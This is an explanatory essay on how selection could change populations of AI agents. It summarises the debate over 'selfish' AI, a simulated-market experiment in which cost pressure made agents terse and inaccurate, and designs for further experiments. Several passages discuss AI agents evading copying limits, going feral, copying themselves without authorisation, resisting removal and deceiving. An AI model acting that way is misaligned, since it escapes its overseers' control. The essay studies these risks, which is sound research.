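# Contained experiments that measure emergent selection in populations of AI agents

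## What selection among AI agents is, and why it needs testing

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, using tools such as a browser or a code editor, under standing instructions called a system prompt. An operator can run many agents at once, copy the ones that do well and switch off the rest. Selection is change in such a population because agents with some heritable trait last longer, or leave more copies, than others. Biologists have studied the process in living things since Darwin, and programmers have used it as a search technique since the 1960s. Researchers have only begun to test whether it could change the behaviour of language-model agents in ways that nobody chose.

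A hypothetical travel company runs twenty copies of a booking agent. The copies share one model, but their system prompts are worded slightly differently. Each Friday the company switches off the ten that cost the most to run and copies each of the other ten, using a language model to reword each new copy's prompt slightly. Two months later the bill has fallen, as the company hoped. The agents have also stopped asking customers to confirm their dates before paying, though no one at the company decided to drop that step. Each confirmation takes an extra exchange with the model, so agents that skip it cost less to run.

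Selection would explain the change, but the rewording model may instead tend to shorten prompts, in which case the line about confirmation would have disappeared whichever agents the company kept. The line may also have disappeared by chance, which is not rare in a population of twenty. The finished prompts look the same in all three cases, but a new Friday rule would fix the fault only if the old rule had caused it.

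### The conditions for selection

The usual test of whether selection can operate comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. In his 1970 formulation, quoted in *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025), individuals in a population differ in form and behaviour, the different forms survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations. He later reduced this to three conditions, which don't mention genes or life. They are variation, differential fitness and heredity, and each is necessary for selection, while the three together are sufficient.

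Selection among AI agents requires variation in the heritable material, meaning whatever passes from an agent to its copy and can differ between agents. This can be a system prompt, a memory file, a tool set, code, or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Two agents with identical prompts will also behave differently on a given day, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, but their copies don't inherit that difference.

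Heredity requires that a copy resemble its parent more than it resembles the rest of the population. The booking agents meet this condition as long as the rewording is slight. If the language model wrote every prompt afresh, the survivors' wording would disappear each Friday and selection could not build on it. Agents can also inherit information through written notes. In tests at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, copies of a small model did better at their task after reading notes left by earlier copies, and the gain grew over several generations, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. Genes do not ordinarily transmit what an animal learns, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* counts the inheritance of acquired traits among the reasons AI could evolve faster than organisms.

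The remaining condition, differential survival or copying, holds when a trait affects which agents survive or get copied. At the travel company, cost has that effect, and so does any trait that lowers cost. If the company had switched off ten agents at random, there would have been no selection, even though variation and heredity were still present.

These conditions are easy to meet, but populations meet them to different degrees. Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which populations range from textbook cases of evolution to marginal ones. Where a population falls depends on, among other things, how faithfully copying works, whether small changes in the heritable material bring small changes in success, and how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than on accident. Most computer viruses are marginal cases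 because they multiply at different rates but have no source of mutation. An AI program that can copy itself perfectly is also marginal until something makes the copies differ.

### Fitness, drift and mutation bias

Fitness is an agent's expected contribution to the later population, whether by surviving, by leaving copies, or both. Suppose one booking agent has a 60% chance of surviving any given Friday and another has a 40% chance. Each survivor gains one copy, so the first contributes an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 agents to the following week and the second 0.8. If those odds stayed the same for three weeks and the copies inherited them, the first agent would have an average of about 1.7 descendants, counting itself if it was still running, and the second about 0.5. Because fitness is an expected value, an agent with high fitness may still be removed in the first week, and another may survive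 for months because it happened to get easy customers.

Drift is change that comes from chance in which agents survive or leave copies. Suppose five of the twenty booking agents carry a line telling them to skip confirmation, the company chooses its ten survivors by lottery, and every copy is exact. In about 15% of such lotteries, the five carriers become eight or more within a week. In another 15%, they fall to two or none. An observer who saw only the rise from five to eight could wrongly credit it to the savings from skipping confirmation. Drift is weaker in larger populations but still present, and populations of agents that run on expensive models usually don't number in the thousands.

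Mutation bias has no close counterpart in the textbook picture of evolution, where mutations arise without regard to what would be useful. The mutation operator is the procedure that changes the heritable material during copying. For language-model agents, it is often another language model instructed to rewrite the prompt, and that model tends to make some changes more often than others. If it drops the confirmation line in one rewrite out of ten and never restores it, fewer than half of all lineages (chains of copies descended from one founding agent) will still have the line after seven rewrites, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. A lottery on Fridays would not prevent this. Boudry and Friederich point out that Lewontin's conditions do not specify where variation comes from, and that it remains unclear whether copying errors or deliberate changes by designers will be its main source in AI.

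### Designed and emergent selection

In designed selection, people state what counts as success and choose which variants to copy. The travel company does this when it ranks its agents by cost. A research example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model produce a new version, and tests that version on two collections of programming problems. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry stresses that human designers chose these benchmarks and that scores on them largely decide which agents have offspring.

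In emergent selection, a trait becomes more or less common because some members of a population survive and multiply more than others, without people having set a score for that trait. The classic case is Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Parasites appeared, and then parasites of those parasites, although no one had scored the programs on parasitism. We could create similar conditions in the travel company by giving each agent an account, letting it earn commissions and pay its own running costs, switching it off when the account was empty and copying it when the account was full. Researchers have run a roughly similar experiment in a simulated market.

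The missing confirmation step falls between the two. The company scored cost and chose the survivors, so the selection was designed, but it did not score confirmation. The step disappeared because it cost money. Cost and confirmation are correlated traits, which change together because they share a cause, so selection on one also changes the other. Darwin described a related case, "unconscious selection", in which breeders changed their animals by keeping the ones they liked, with no further plan. A developer can therefore control all the copying and still get a population with traits that nobody asked for.

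### The dispute over selfish AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection would make advanced AI selfish. As Boudry and Friederich summarise his case, AI developed in a competitive economy will meet Lewontin's conditions, because there will be many systems, they will differ in fitness, and developers will retain and copy some of their features. Selection in nature mostly produces creatures that look after themselves. Altruism evolves where it helps relatives or where the favour is returned, and Hendrycks doubts that either will hold for AI systems far more capable than people. Copying software is also much quicker than raising young. His argument relies only on competition and copying, and doesn't require a malicious developer or a mistake in the code.

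Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions may be met but deny that selfishness will spread as a result. Lewontin's definition covers the breeding of dogs as well as the evolution of wolves. Dog breeders killed the dogs that bit, or kept them from breeding, and over generations this produced many meek and obedient animals. They argue that Hendrycks can get from "selection occurs" to "selfishness spreads" only by shifting from the minimal definition to a narrower one, in which selection is blind and unguided. In biology, control of reproduction distinguishes domestication from blind selection. By that criterion AI is domesticated, because GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and leaving slightly different copies of itself.

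The two philosophers caution that this offers only limited comfort. An army that selects its AI systems for lethality has also domesticated them, in the technical sense. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems went "feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without supervision. They add that systems beyond human control might plan their own evolution with foresight, which would not be blind selection either. But foresight does not rule out selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers AI systems that design their successors, and finds that the traits of later systems still depend on how successfully earlier ones designed and propagated descendants.

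In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments and control erodes. This distinction is close to those between domestication and ferality and between designed and emergent selection. They are much less confident, though, that breeder scenarios are safe. Farmers bred cattle for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helps an animal escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and human control depends on humans having an advantage in that ability. On this view, obedience and ability are negatively correlated, so selecting for ability would tend to reduce obedience.

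Their other strong argument is that any imperfect limit on the copying of AI systems would select most strongly for whatever got around it, just as antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply. The argument does not depend on superior intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates mammals.

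Boudry replied in the essay on the Darwin Gödel Machine and Tierra, and condensed the reply into a commentary for PNAS in July. He observes that chess programs have grown stronger for decades without becoming harder to control. Müller and colleagues had objected that, once anyone can download and modify a model, many different users shape what survives, and some of them want engagement or offensive power rather than docility. Boudry calls this a world of many breeders, like the one that produced medieval crops, and thinks their differing tastes make it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. He also asks for evidence that deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations, which a Darwinian account of deception requires, whereas AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by training against it. In *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that a deployed language model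 has no stake in deceiving anyone, since a gene's future frequency depends on whether its bearer's deception succeeds and nothing comparable holds for the model.

The chess comparison is the weakest of these points. Boudry's paper with Friederich describes a chess program as having no conception of what it is or how it interacts with the world, but developers have strong reasons to build agents that do have one. The point about evidence is much better. Müller and colleagues rely on examples of selfish replication from organisms and simple digital worlds, and it is unclear whether these carry over to agents whose behaviour depends on a model that companies have trained to be helpful.

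*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), which appeared the same month, argues that people can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour, so a breeder may miss a rare and catastrophic failure. It invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify delay when the possible damage is irreversible. It also cites reports that AI systems have already copied themselves, in some cases without authorisation, but concedes that evolution did not produce this ability.

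By October 2026, self-copying by AI models had been partly demonstrated. According to Hindustan Times' *Claude maker Anthropic warns AI models can replicate themselves by 2026 end*, Anthropic found that smaller models could do many of the separate steps but struggled to complete the whole process reliably, and it reported success only on a simplified test network. On 12 October, the company warned that autonomous copying across the internet could become possible by the end of the year. Some experts quoted in The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* considered this forecast exaggerated or hypothetical. Anthropic's tests did not show that any system had spread on its own across the open internet.

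### Disagreements that an experiment could settle

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that whether to call breeding "natural selection" is a dispute about words. How much precaution a small chance of disaster warrants is a question of values, which experiments on laboratory populations will not settle. Several of the other disagreements are about what happens to populations under stated conditions, and experimenters can test those by creating the conditions.

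The claim that selection for ability erodes control is the most direct to test. An experimenter could copy the agents that succeed at a harmless task and check every few generations whether the agents still obey an instruction to stop, when obeying does not help them get copied. Müller and colleagues would expect obedience to decline as ability rises, and Boudry would expect no such link. The experiment also needs a neutral run, in which agents are still copied and rewritten, but survival and copying are random with respect to traits. Without it, a decline in obedience that occurred only because the rewriter happened to drop stop instructions would look like evidence for Müller and colleagues' view.

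Boudry's world of many breeders can also be tested by comparing a population under one selector with a population under ten selectors that have different preferences. If he is right, the second population should show a wider range of behaviour. Müller and colleagues would instead look at whether traits that the first selector removed come back once later selectors take over.

The two camps also differ, less openly, about what happens when agents borrow from one another. Boudry and Friederich argue that sharing improvements across lineages tangles the lines of descent and weakens selection. Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, draws the opposite lesson from bacteria, which acquire resistance by taking up genes that unrelated lineages have already evolved instead of waiting for the right mutation. Both could be right at different rates of exchange. An experimenter can vary how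 often agents read each other's notes and find the point at which borrowing stops speeding up adaptation and starts to interfere with it.

Boudry holds that a drive for self-preservation would have to be programmed in or evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection. But language-model agents start from a model trained on a great deal of text about self-preservation, so a small change to a prompt may be enough to produce the relevant behaviour. If agents that resist removal spread within a few dozen generations, and faster than in neutral runs, his estimate is wrong for agents of this type. If they do not, the result supports his estimate only for the environments tested, and only if the experimenters had a way to recognise the conditions for selection. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) tries to provide one with a checklist for evolvable systems.

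## An experiment in a simulated market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the travel company's Friday rule. Their twenty agents solved arithmetic problems instead of booking trips, and an agent left the population when it ran out of money. One version of the market charged agents for tokens, the chunks of text that a language model produces, but charged nothing for wrong answers. After 25 rounds, the share of correct answers had fallen from 37% to 10%.

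### One round of the market

All the agents run on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differ only in their system prompts. The researchers switched off the model's separate thinking mode, so an agent can work through a calculation only in its answer.

Each round begins with arithmetic on five-digit numbers. The program then adjusts each agent's balance and removes any bankrupt agents. To replace each one, it has the language model rewrite the system prompt of one of the five most profitable agents, then starts a new agent with the rewritten prompt.

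The two markets differ in what agents pay for. In the accuracy market, an agent pays a fine for each wrong answer and can use any number of tokens. In the token market, it pays for every token and nothing for wrong answers.

This example uses invented amounts to show how the token market works. Suppose an agent starts with 150 credits, attempts one problem a round, earns 5 credits for any answer, right or wrong, and pays 1 credit for every 10 tokens it writes. If it writes 310 tokens a round, it pays 31 credits and earns 5, a loss of 26. Its balance is 20 after five rounds and −6 after the sixth, so it goes bankrupt even if all its answers are right. An agent that writes 40 tokens gains 1 credit a round and has 156 after six rounds. One that writes 150 tokens, about half as many as the first, loses 10 credits a round and goes bankrupt in round 16.

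Neither the agents nor the model that rewrites the prompts is told how the payments work. The agents get no feedback on their answers and remember nothing from earlier rounds. An agent therefore can't work out that tokens are expensive and shorten its answers. The payments can affect later agents only by determining which prompts are kept and copied.

Training cannot explain the results either, because every agent uses the same model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights for a given model ID never change, although updates to the software around the model occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. These are very unlikely to have raised one market's accuracy to 94% and lowered the other's to 10%.

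The researchers ran each market ten times. They also did ten neutral runs, which replaced two agents a round at random.

### What happened to the populations

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Agents that completed a task, all ten runs | 386 | 685 | 680 |
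| Founding lineages left at the end (mean) | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final agents from the largest lineage (mean) | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Token use rose in the accuracy market and fell in the token market. In the neutral run it went from 310 to 383 tokens.

The most useful tests compare the final round of each market with that of the neutral runs. Every token-market run ended with lower token use than every neutral run (p = 0.002), and accuracy was also lower (p = 0.005). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work. The accuracy market ended with higher accuracy than the neutral runs (p = 0.041), but the difference in token use could be due to chance (p = 0.212). Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four changes to selection, but not the rise in token use in the accuracy market.

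They also tested whether each population had changed since its first round. For the fall in accuracy in the token market, the paper gives an adjusted p-value of 0.020 in its table and 0.016 in its text. The adjustment accounts for the greater chance of a false alarm when several tests are run. Both values are below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the fall is statistically significant.

The heritable material is ordinary English, so anyone can read what spread. Late prompts in the accuracy market included "You are a rigorous mathematics assistant" and "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". These fragments don't show how common such wording was, because the researchers picked them as illustrations. But the full set of prompts is public, so counting would be easy.

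The family trees support the same conclusion. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every final agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in a neutral run. Some lineages disappear even without selection, and the neutral runs lost about thirteen of their twenty. The accuracy market ended with 5.1 lineages, compared with 6.7 in the neutral runs, but it had far fewer replacements, about 19 per run. If those replacements had been random, about ten lineages should have survived, roughly twice as many as did.

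All this took very few generations. Even in the token market, about 50 replacements were spread over twenty places, so each place was refilled two or three times on average. The experiment shows that when a language model writes the mutations, one copy can differ from its parent by a whole new policy, so estimates based on small genetic changes may predict far too many generations. It doesn't refute Boudry's estimate of thousands of generations for a drive for self-preservation, which may be much harder to produce than terseness.

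### Why charging for tokens lowered accuracy

Agents that wrote more also got more sums right. Across all 1,751 agents that completed a task, the correlation between average token use and accuracy was 0.82, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was still 0.78 in the neutral run, so it can't be explained entirely by two markets selecting in opposite directions, with one producing terse, inaccurate agents and the other wordy, accurate ones. Many of the agents are close relatives with similar prompts, so they are not independent cases, and the correlation is less certain than their number suggests.

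Token use and accuracy are thus correlated traits, because writing out the working increases both. A language model that writes out the steps of a long sum can use each step to get the next one right, while one that answers at once has to produce the whole result without them. When the token market removed agents that wrote a lot, it also removed the ones that worked through the steps.

Earlier tests on other models suggest why accuracy collapsed instead of slipping a little. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) gave several models 31 instructions about how to write out their reasoning. On one set of mathematics questions, GPT-4o got 81% right with 586 tokens when told to think step by step, and 79% right with 189 tokens when told not to use proper grammar. When told to give just the final answer, it used 10 tokens and got 42% right. Accuracy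 fell by 2 percentage points over the first two-thirds of the reduction in tokens, and by 37 points over the rest.

Lee and colleagues explain this with a threshold. Each question needs some minimum number of tokens, and the model usually fails if it uses fewer. The token market rewarded cuts even below that minimum, because an agent that cut its working from 190 tokens to 10 saved money and lost none for the resulting errors.

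A small fine for wrong answers might therefore greatly change the outcome. With both prices in force, the market could favour agents that cut padding but still show their working. Pilgrim and colleagues name mixed incentives as a follow-up experiment, which would be the most useful one for developers because most real operators care about both cost and quality, even if they measure cost much more carefully.

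### How much of the change selection explains

Accuracy in the neutral run rose 29 points, from 38% to 67%, slightly more than it fell in the token market. The p-value was 0.039 before adjustment and 0.117 after, so the rise is not significant by the usual standard. But a test with only ten runs can easily miss a real trend, and token use also rose.

The most likely cause is mutation bias, since a language model asked to rewrite an arithmetic agent's prompt may tend to add advice about care and method. Such habits can be strong. In *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026), language models rewrote small programs 300 times in a row without any selection, and the programs kept returning to a few forms. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out some bias, and say they included the neutral run so that nobody would mistake this bias for selection.

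This kind of bias strengthens the case for selection in the token market. If rewriting tends to make prompts longer and agents more accurate, selection had to overcome that tendency to bring accuracy down to 10%. The two conditions replaced agents at almost the same rate, 1.99 and 2 per round, so they went through similar amounts of rewriting. The gap between 67% and 10% is therefore the fair measure of selection's effect, and it is about twice the fall from 37% to 10%.

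The accuracy market is harder to judge, because selection and bias would both push accuracy up. Subtracting the neutral run's gain of 29 points from the market's gain of 57 leaves 28 for selection. But the two gains aren't directly comparable, because the accuracy market went through less rewriting. Over ten runs, it produced 186 new agents that went on to complete a task, while the neutral run produced 480. Turnover was low in the accuracy market presumably because few agents went bankrupt once most were answering correctly.

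If every rewrite added the same amount of accuracy, 186 of them would have added about 11 points, not 29, and selection would account for about 46 of the 57 points. This estimate is rough, since a rewrite may improve a poor prompt more than a good one. But the neutral run had more opportunities to improve through bias alone, so the comparison probably understates the effect of selection.

The same mismatch weakens the paper's one negative finding, that token use did not rise significantly more in the accuracy market than in the neutral run. The neutral run had over twice as much rewriting, which pushed its token use up. A neutral run with matched turnover might have shown a clear difference, or none if selection mostly favoured prompts that made agents check their work without writing much more.

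### The rule that chose the parents

The researchers decided that bankrupt agents would leave and that their replacements would get their prompts from the five most profitable agents. Real markets don't require a failed business to be replaced by a copy of one of its richest competitors. The rule also makes selection strong, since only a quarter of the population can supply prompts at any time.

Pilgrim and colleagues reply that the rule captures what operators do when they try different prompts, drop the ones that perform badly and copy the ones that do well. That is a fair description of the travel company, and probably of many real firms. They also concede that their design resembles an evolutionary algorithm, in which a programmer scores candidate solutions and breeds from the best. In their design, the score is profit. Token use in the token market was therefore under designed selection,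 while accuracy was in the same position as the travel company's confirmation step. Whether a trait that changes under a written survival rule counts as emergent is partly a question of definition.

Engineers already use similar rules on purpose. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for the right to act, pay one another and collect rewards when a task succeeds. The system removes agents whose wealth falls below zero and makes new ones by rewriting the prompts of wealthy agents. On mathematics problems, a population of agents based on a small Llama model improved from 15.9% to 57.0%. Bankruptcy and copying improved this population because its agents earned money by helping to solve problems. Much the same rules made agents worse in the token market, where the only way to get ahead was to write less.

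Agents in the simulated market cannot trade, talk or set prices. Pilgrim and colleagues left these abilities out so that collusion or strategy could not produce the result, and they argue that a more realistic market would have made the cause harder to find. That is a good reason to keep a first experiment simple, but the experiment provides little evidence about markets where agents can respond to one another, for instance by refusing to deal with agents that give bad answers.

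The researchers compare the cheap and useless agents of the token market to the selfish AI that Hendrycks predicted, but stress that no agent was pursuing its own interest. The comparison goes too far, because the agents did what the payments favoured and neither deceived anyone nor resisted removal. Boudry's request for evidence on deception is still unanswered. The experiment does support the more modest worry about the missing confirmation step, which Boudry's comparison with dog breeding tends to obscure.

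How often this happens outside the laboratory depends on whether people check the agents' answers. Most companies pay for the tokens their agents use, so some pressure towards brevity is common. If they also test the answers, an agent that guesses will soon score badly. Pilgrim and colleagues expect trouble mainly where people can't verify the answers or don't bother to. Legal summaries and medical advice might be examples, since an error there can take months to surface.

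### One model and one task

The researchers tested one model on one kind of problem, after adjusting the rewriting instructions, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. They chose five-digit numbers because agents in the pilot got about half the problems right, which left room for accuracy to rise or fall. These choices are sensible for a demonstration, and the researchers claim no more than that, but they make the result a poor guide to how often such collapses occur. With easier problems, agents might have answered correctly without writing out any steps, and charging for tokens would then have done little harm.

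The link between tokens and accuracy also varies between models. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, tested 53 models on basic mathematics. The standard version of Phi-4 averaged 379 tokens and got 79% right, while a version trained to reason at length averaged 6,781 and got 70%. These are two different models, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if one of them wrote less. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes the usual relation in reasoning models as an inverted U, where accuracy first rises with length and then falls. A population whose responses started out longer than the most accurate length could come to use fewer tokens and become more accurate at the same time, until selection made its responses shorter than that length.

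Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* page lists that model, released in February 2026, as a legacy product, and shows that thinking is always on in the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. An agent built on either could follow an instruction to stay silent and still work through the sum before answering. Whether accuracy would survive a token market depends on whether the market charges for thinking and how far a system prompt can reduce the thinking.

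## What the agents inherit and how it changes

The agents in the simulated market passed on only a system prompt. Pilgrim and colleagues could have let copies inherit a memory file or a set of tools as well, and other traits might then have spread. An experimenter therefore first has to choose what the agents can inherit.

### From prompts to weights

An agent consists of a model and the files and programs around it, which engineers call the harness. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) divides the harness into memory, which the agent can read and write between calls to the model; skills, which are tools and routines it can run; and protocols, such as system prompts and rule files. Copies of an agent can inherit any of these, as well as the model's weights or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that developers train without changing the original ones.

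| Material | Fidelity of copying | Readable? | Speed of change | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Exact as a file, loose if a model rewrites it | Yes | Seconds | From almost none to very large |
| Memory file | Exact at first, but each agent keeps editing its own | Yes, until it grows too long | Continuous during a run | Depends on which entries the agent looks up |
| Tools and code | Exact, but a faulty rewrite may not run | Yes, for programmers | Minutes | Large, since they determine what an agent can do |
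| Adapter | Exact, but retraining changes many numbers at once | No | Usually hours of training | Often large |
| Full weights | Exact, but the files are very big | No | Hours to months of training | Largest |

A computer can copy all five perfectly. A language model may not, and whether its copy is faithful depends on what counts as the same text. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues distinguish identical wording, identical numerical representations inside the model, and similar meaning. They repeatedly fed models their own output. A small Qwen model settled into repeating itself after a median of 13 steps, while the larger Mistral took 191 on average and kept rewording what it repeated, for example by replacing "essential" with "vital". An experimenter who looked only for exact matches would miss most of what such a model passes on.

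Adapters and weights can change behaviour a great deal, but nobody can read them to see which trait has spread. In *PEAM* (2026), an agent with one shared adapter trained on its experience of Minecraft completed 48.5% of a set of long tasks, compared with 6.1% for an agent with no memory. This shows that adapters can carry useful experience, but not that they work better than written notes. Full weights carry something like a personal style. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) tested 318 features of agents' behaviour and found 179 that recurred when the same model did the same task. Only 79 also held across types of task and distinguished one model from another.

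Prompts or short memory files are the best choice for a first experiment because they are easy to change and leave a record that anyone can check. The text can be split across several files, as in *GUARD* (2026), where agents keep their rules, skills and memories in separate plain-text files while the model's weights stay fixed.

### Inherited text that barely matters

Agents may ignore written material they inherit. In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues tested whether agents acted on a heritable disposition towards kin. The agents, which run on GPT-4o-mini, live on a grid where they gather sugar and starve without it. They can move, stay put, reproduce or attack a neighbour, and the winner of a fight takes the loser's sugar. Each agent has a number between −1 and 1, which its offspring inherit with a small random change. The researchers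 told the agents in the system prompt that a larger gap between two agents' numbers makes them more aggressive towards each other.

The gap had hardly any effect. Its correlation with attacking was 0.024 for adjacent agents and 0.019 for all visible ones, so it explained less than 0.1% of the variance in attack decisions. The number of visible neighbours had a correlation of 0.46. Both small correlations were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the researchers analysed tens of thousands of decisions, and even a trivial effect can be significant in a sample that large.

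The share of variance slightly understates the strength of the disposition, because attacks were rare and a factor can change the odds of a rare event considerably while explaining very little of its variance. Among agents with six or more others in view, the attack rate was 6.0% where the average gap was smallest and 12.3% where it was largest, although the second figure comes from only 219 decisions.

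The inherited number also had an unintended effect. Agents attacked neighbours whose number was close to −1 at 2.01% of opportunities, and those close to +1 at 1.35%. Moroni and colleagues suggest that the model may associate negative numbers with threat. If so, selection could favour positive numbers in this population, even though the instructions about kin had almost no effect.

In *Evolutionary Ecology of Words* (Suzuki and Arita, 2025), 80 agents move around a 16-by-16 grid, each carrying an animal's name as heritable text that determines the outcome of every contest. When one agent challenges a neighbour, Google's Gemma 2 model judges which animal is stronger, and if the challenger wins, its word overwrites its opponent's. Each word also has a 5% chance per step of mutating into another name that the model proposes. Chance affects which words meet, but the program stores and reuses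 each verdict, so the same pair always has the same winner.

The ten trials of 300 steps ended with different dominant species, including Amur tigers in one, blue whales in another and megalodon, an extinct giant shark, in a third. Suzuki and Arita then ran 200 agents for 2,000 steps. Poisonous species replaced blue whales, and the golden poison frog led until about step 1,700. A malaria parasite then reached as much as 60% of the population, although the researchers had asked the model for animal species and the parasite is not an animal. The run produced 3,704 different names. Contests clearly affected which names spread, but the model's proposals determined which names could enter, and without a neutral run it is hard to tell how much of the succession those proposals explain.

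### A pilot test for heritable effect

An experimenter can first run a pilot, without deaths or selection, to check whether the heritable material affects the trait of interest. The experimenter writes several variants of the material, starts a few fresh agents from each and gives them all the same tasks. Agents with the same variant differ only because the model's output is partly random. If the trait differs more between variants than among agents with the same variant, the material affects it.

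Suppose the travel company tries three prompts, with four agents on each, and counts how often each agent confirms the dates in ten bookings.

| Prompt | Confirmations by each agent | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 7, 7, 8 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 5, 8, 6, 5 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 3, 4, 3, 6 | 4 | 2 |

The variance within each prompt is 2. The variance of the three means is 4, but this includes some noise because each mean averages only four noisy counts. The noise contributes 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, leaving 3.5 for real differences between prompts. The heritable share of the variance is therefore 3.5 ÷ (3.5 + 2), or about 64%.

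Three prompts are far too few for a reliable estimate. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed data, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%. Adding prompts would narrow it much more than adding agents per prompt. If the split of variance stayed the same, running forty agents on each of the three prompts would raise the lower end only to about 31%, while spreading those 120 agents over thirty prompts, with four on each, would give an interval of about 47% to 78%.

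A result for one trait is weak evidence about another. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) made a similar comparison for simulated cars driven by a language model, and found that the standard deviation from call to call was 1.0 to 4.8 times that of the stable differences between cars. At the upper end, stable differences would account for only about 4% of the variance. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), by contrast, agents with the same model and prompt barely differed in how they learned during a game, though the style of prompting did make a difference.

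This test uses exact copies, so it can't show whether a trait survives rewriting. To find out, the experimenter has the mutation operator rewrite each prompt many times and tests the offspring in the same way. Suppose the offspring of prompts A, B and C average 6, 5 and 4 confirmations. The parents' means were 2 apart and the offspring's are 1 apart, so the offspring inherited half of the difference. The overall average also fell from 6 to 5 without selection, which is mutation bias. A trait with a large heritable share in the pilot can still be a poor candidate for selection if rewriting removes most of the differences between prompts.

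### Three ways to make a variant

The simplest mutation operators make random edits. Moroni and colleagues, for example, add a small random amount to the inherited number. These edits have no preferred direction, except where the number reaches its limits. Random edits work less well on written prompts, because changing letters mostly produces spelling mistakes. A language model can usually interpret the misspelled sentence correctly, so the copies have different text but behave alike.

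A language model can write variants that make sense and differ in substance. Pilgrim and colleagues asked theirs to rewrite each prompt "with variation", allowing it to add or remove constraints and change the framing, without mentioning any goal. The drawback of this method is mutation bias, which is hard to remove by rewording the request. The convergence that Gurkan and colleagues found in rewritten programs persisted across 50 versions of the prompt and seven models. Suzuki and Arita had a milder version of the problem. Their model tended to give the same replacement for a given word, so they asked it for ten candidates and drew one at random. This makes the mutations more varied, but they are still limited to the candidates the model generates.

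Other operators use information about what the population is supposed to achieve. *GUARD* edits an agent's files using a score from the system's own review of its work. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also gives the component that proposes edits a history of earlier edits, with the reasons for each, its predicted effects and its actual effects. Such an operator has foresight in the sense that it can reject a change it predicts will fail before any agent has tried it.

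When the operator that rewrites the prompts knows the goal, it is hard to tell selection from design. If the travel company told its rewriting model to cut costs, the model might delete the confirmation line from all ten new prompts on the first Friday. Half the agents would then skip confirmation, no matter which ten the company had kept. Selection could still add to the change in later weeks, but both causes would make skipping more common. An experiment on emergent selection should therefore start with an operator that doesn't know the goal. One that does is a useful second condition because many developers already improve their agents that way.

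### Cooperation over ten generations

The problem affects one of the earliest experiments on populations of language-model agents, Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Groups of twelve agents play a donor game, and each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents form pairs, and one member of each pair can give some of its units to the other, which receives twice that amount. The agents all get richer if they all give, but each can do better in the short run by giving nothing.

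No two agents meet twice, so an agent cannot repay a favour directly. But donors see how much the recipient gave in the previous round, how much its partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. Donors can therefore refuse to help an agent that gave little, or excuse it if its partner had also given little.

After twelve rounds, the richer half of the group survives. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, with an instruction to modify this advice into their own strategies. The process continues for ten generations. Every agent's system prompt includes an instruction to maximise its units and the rule that the best-performing half will survive.

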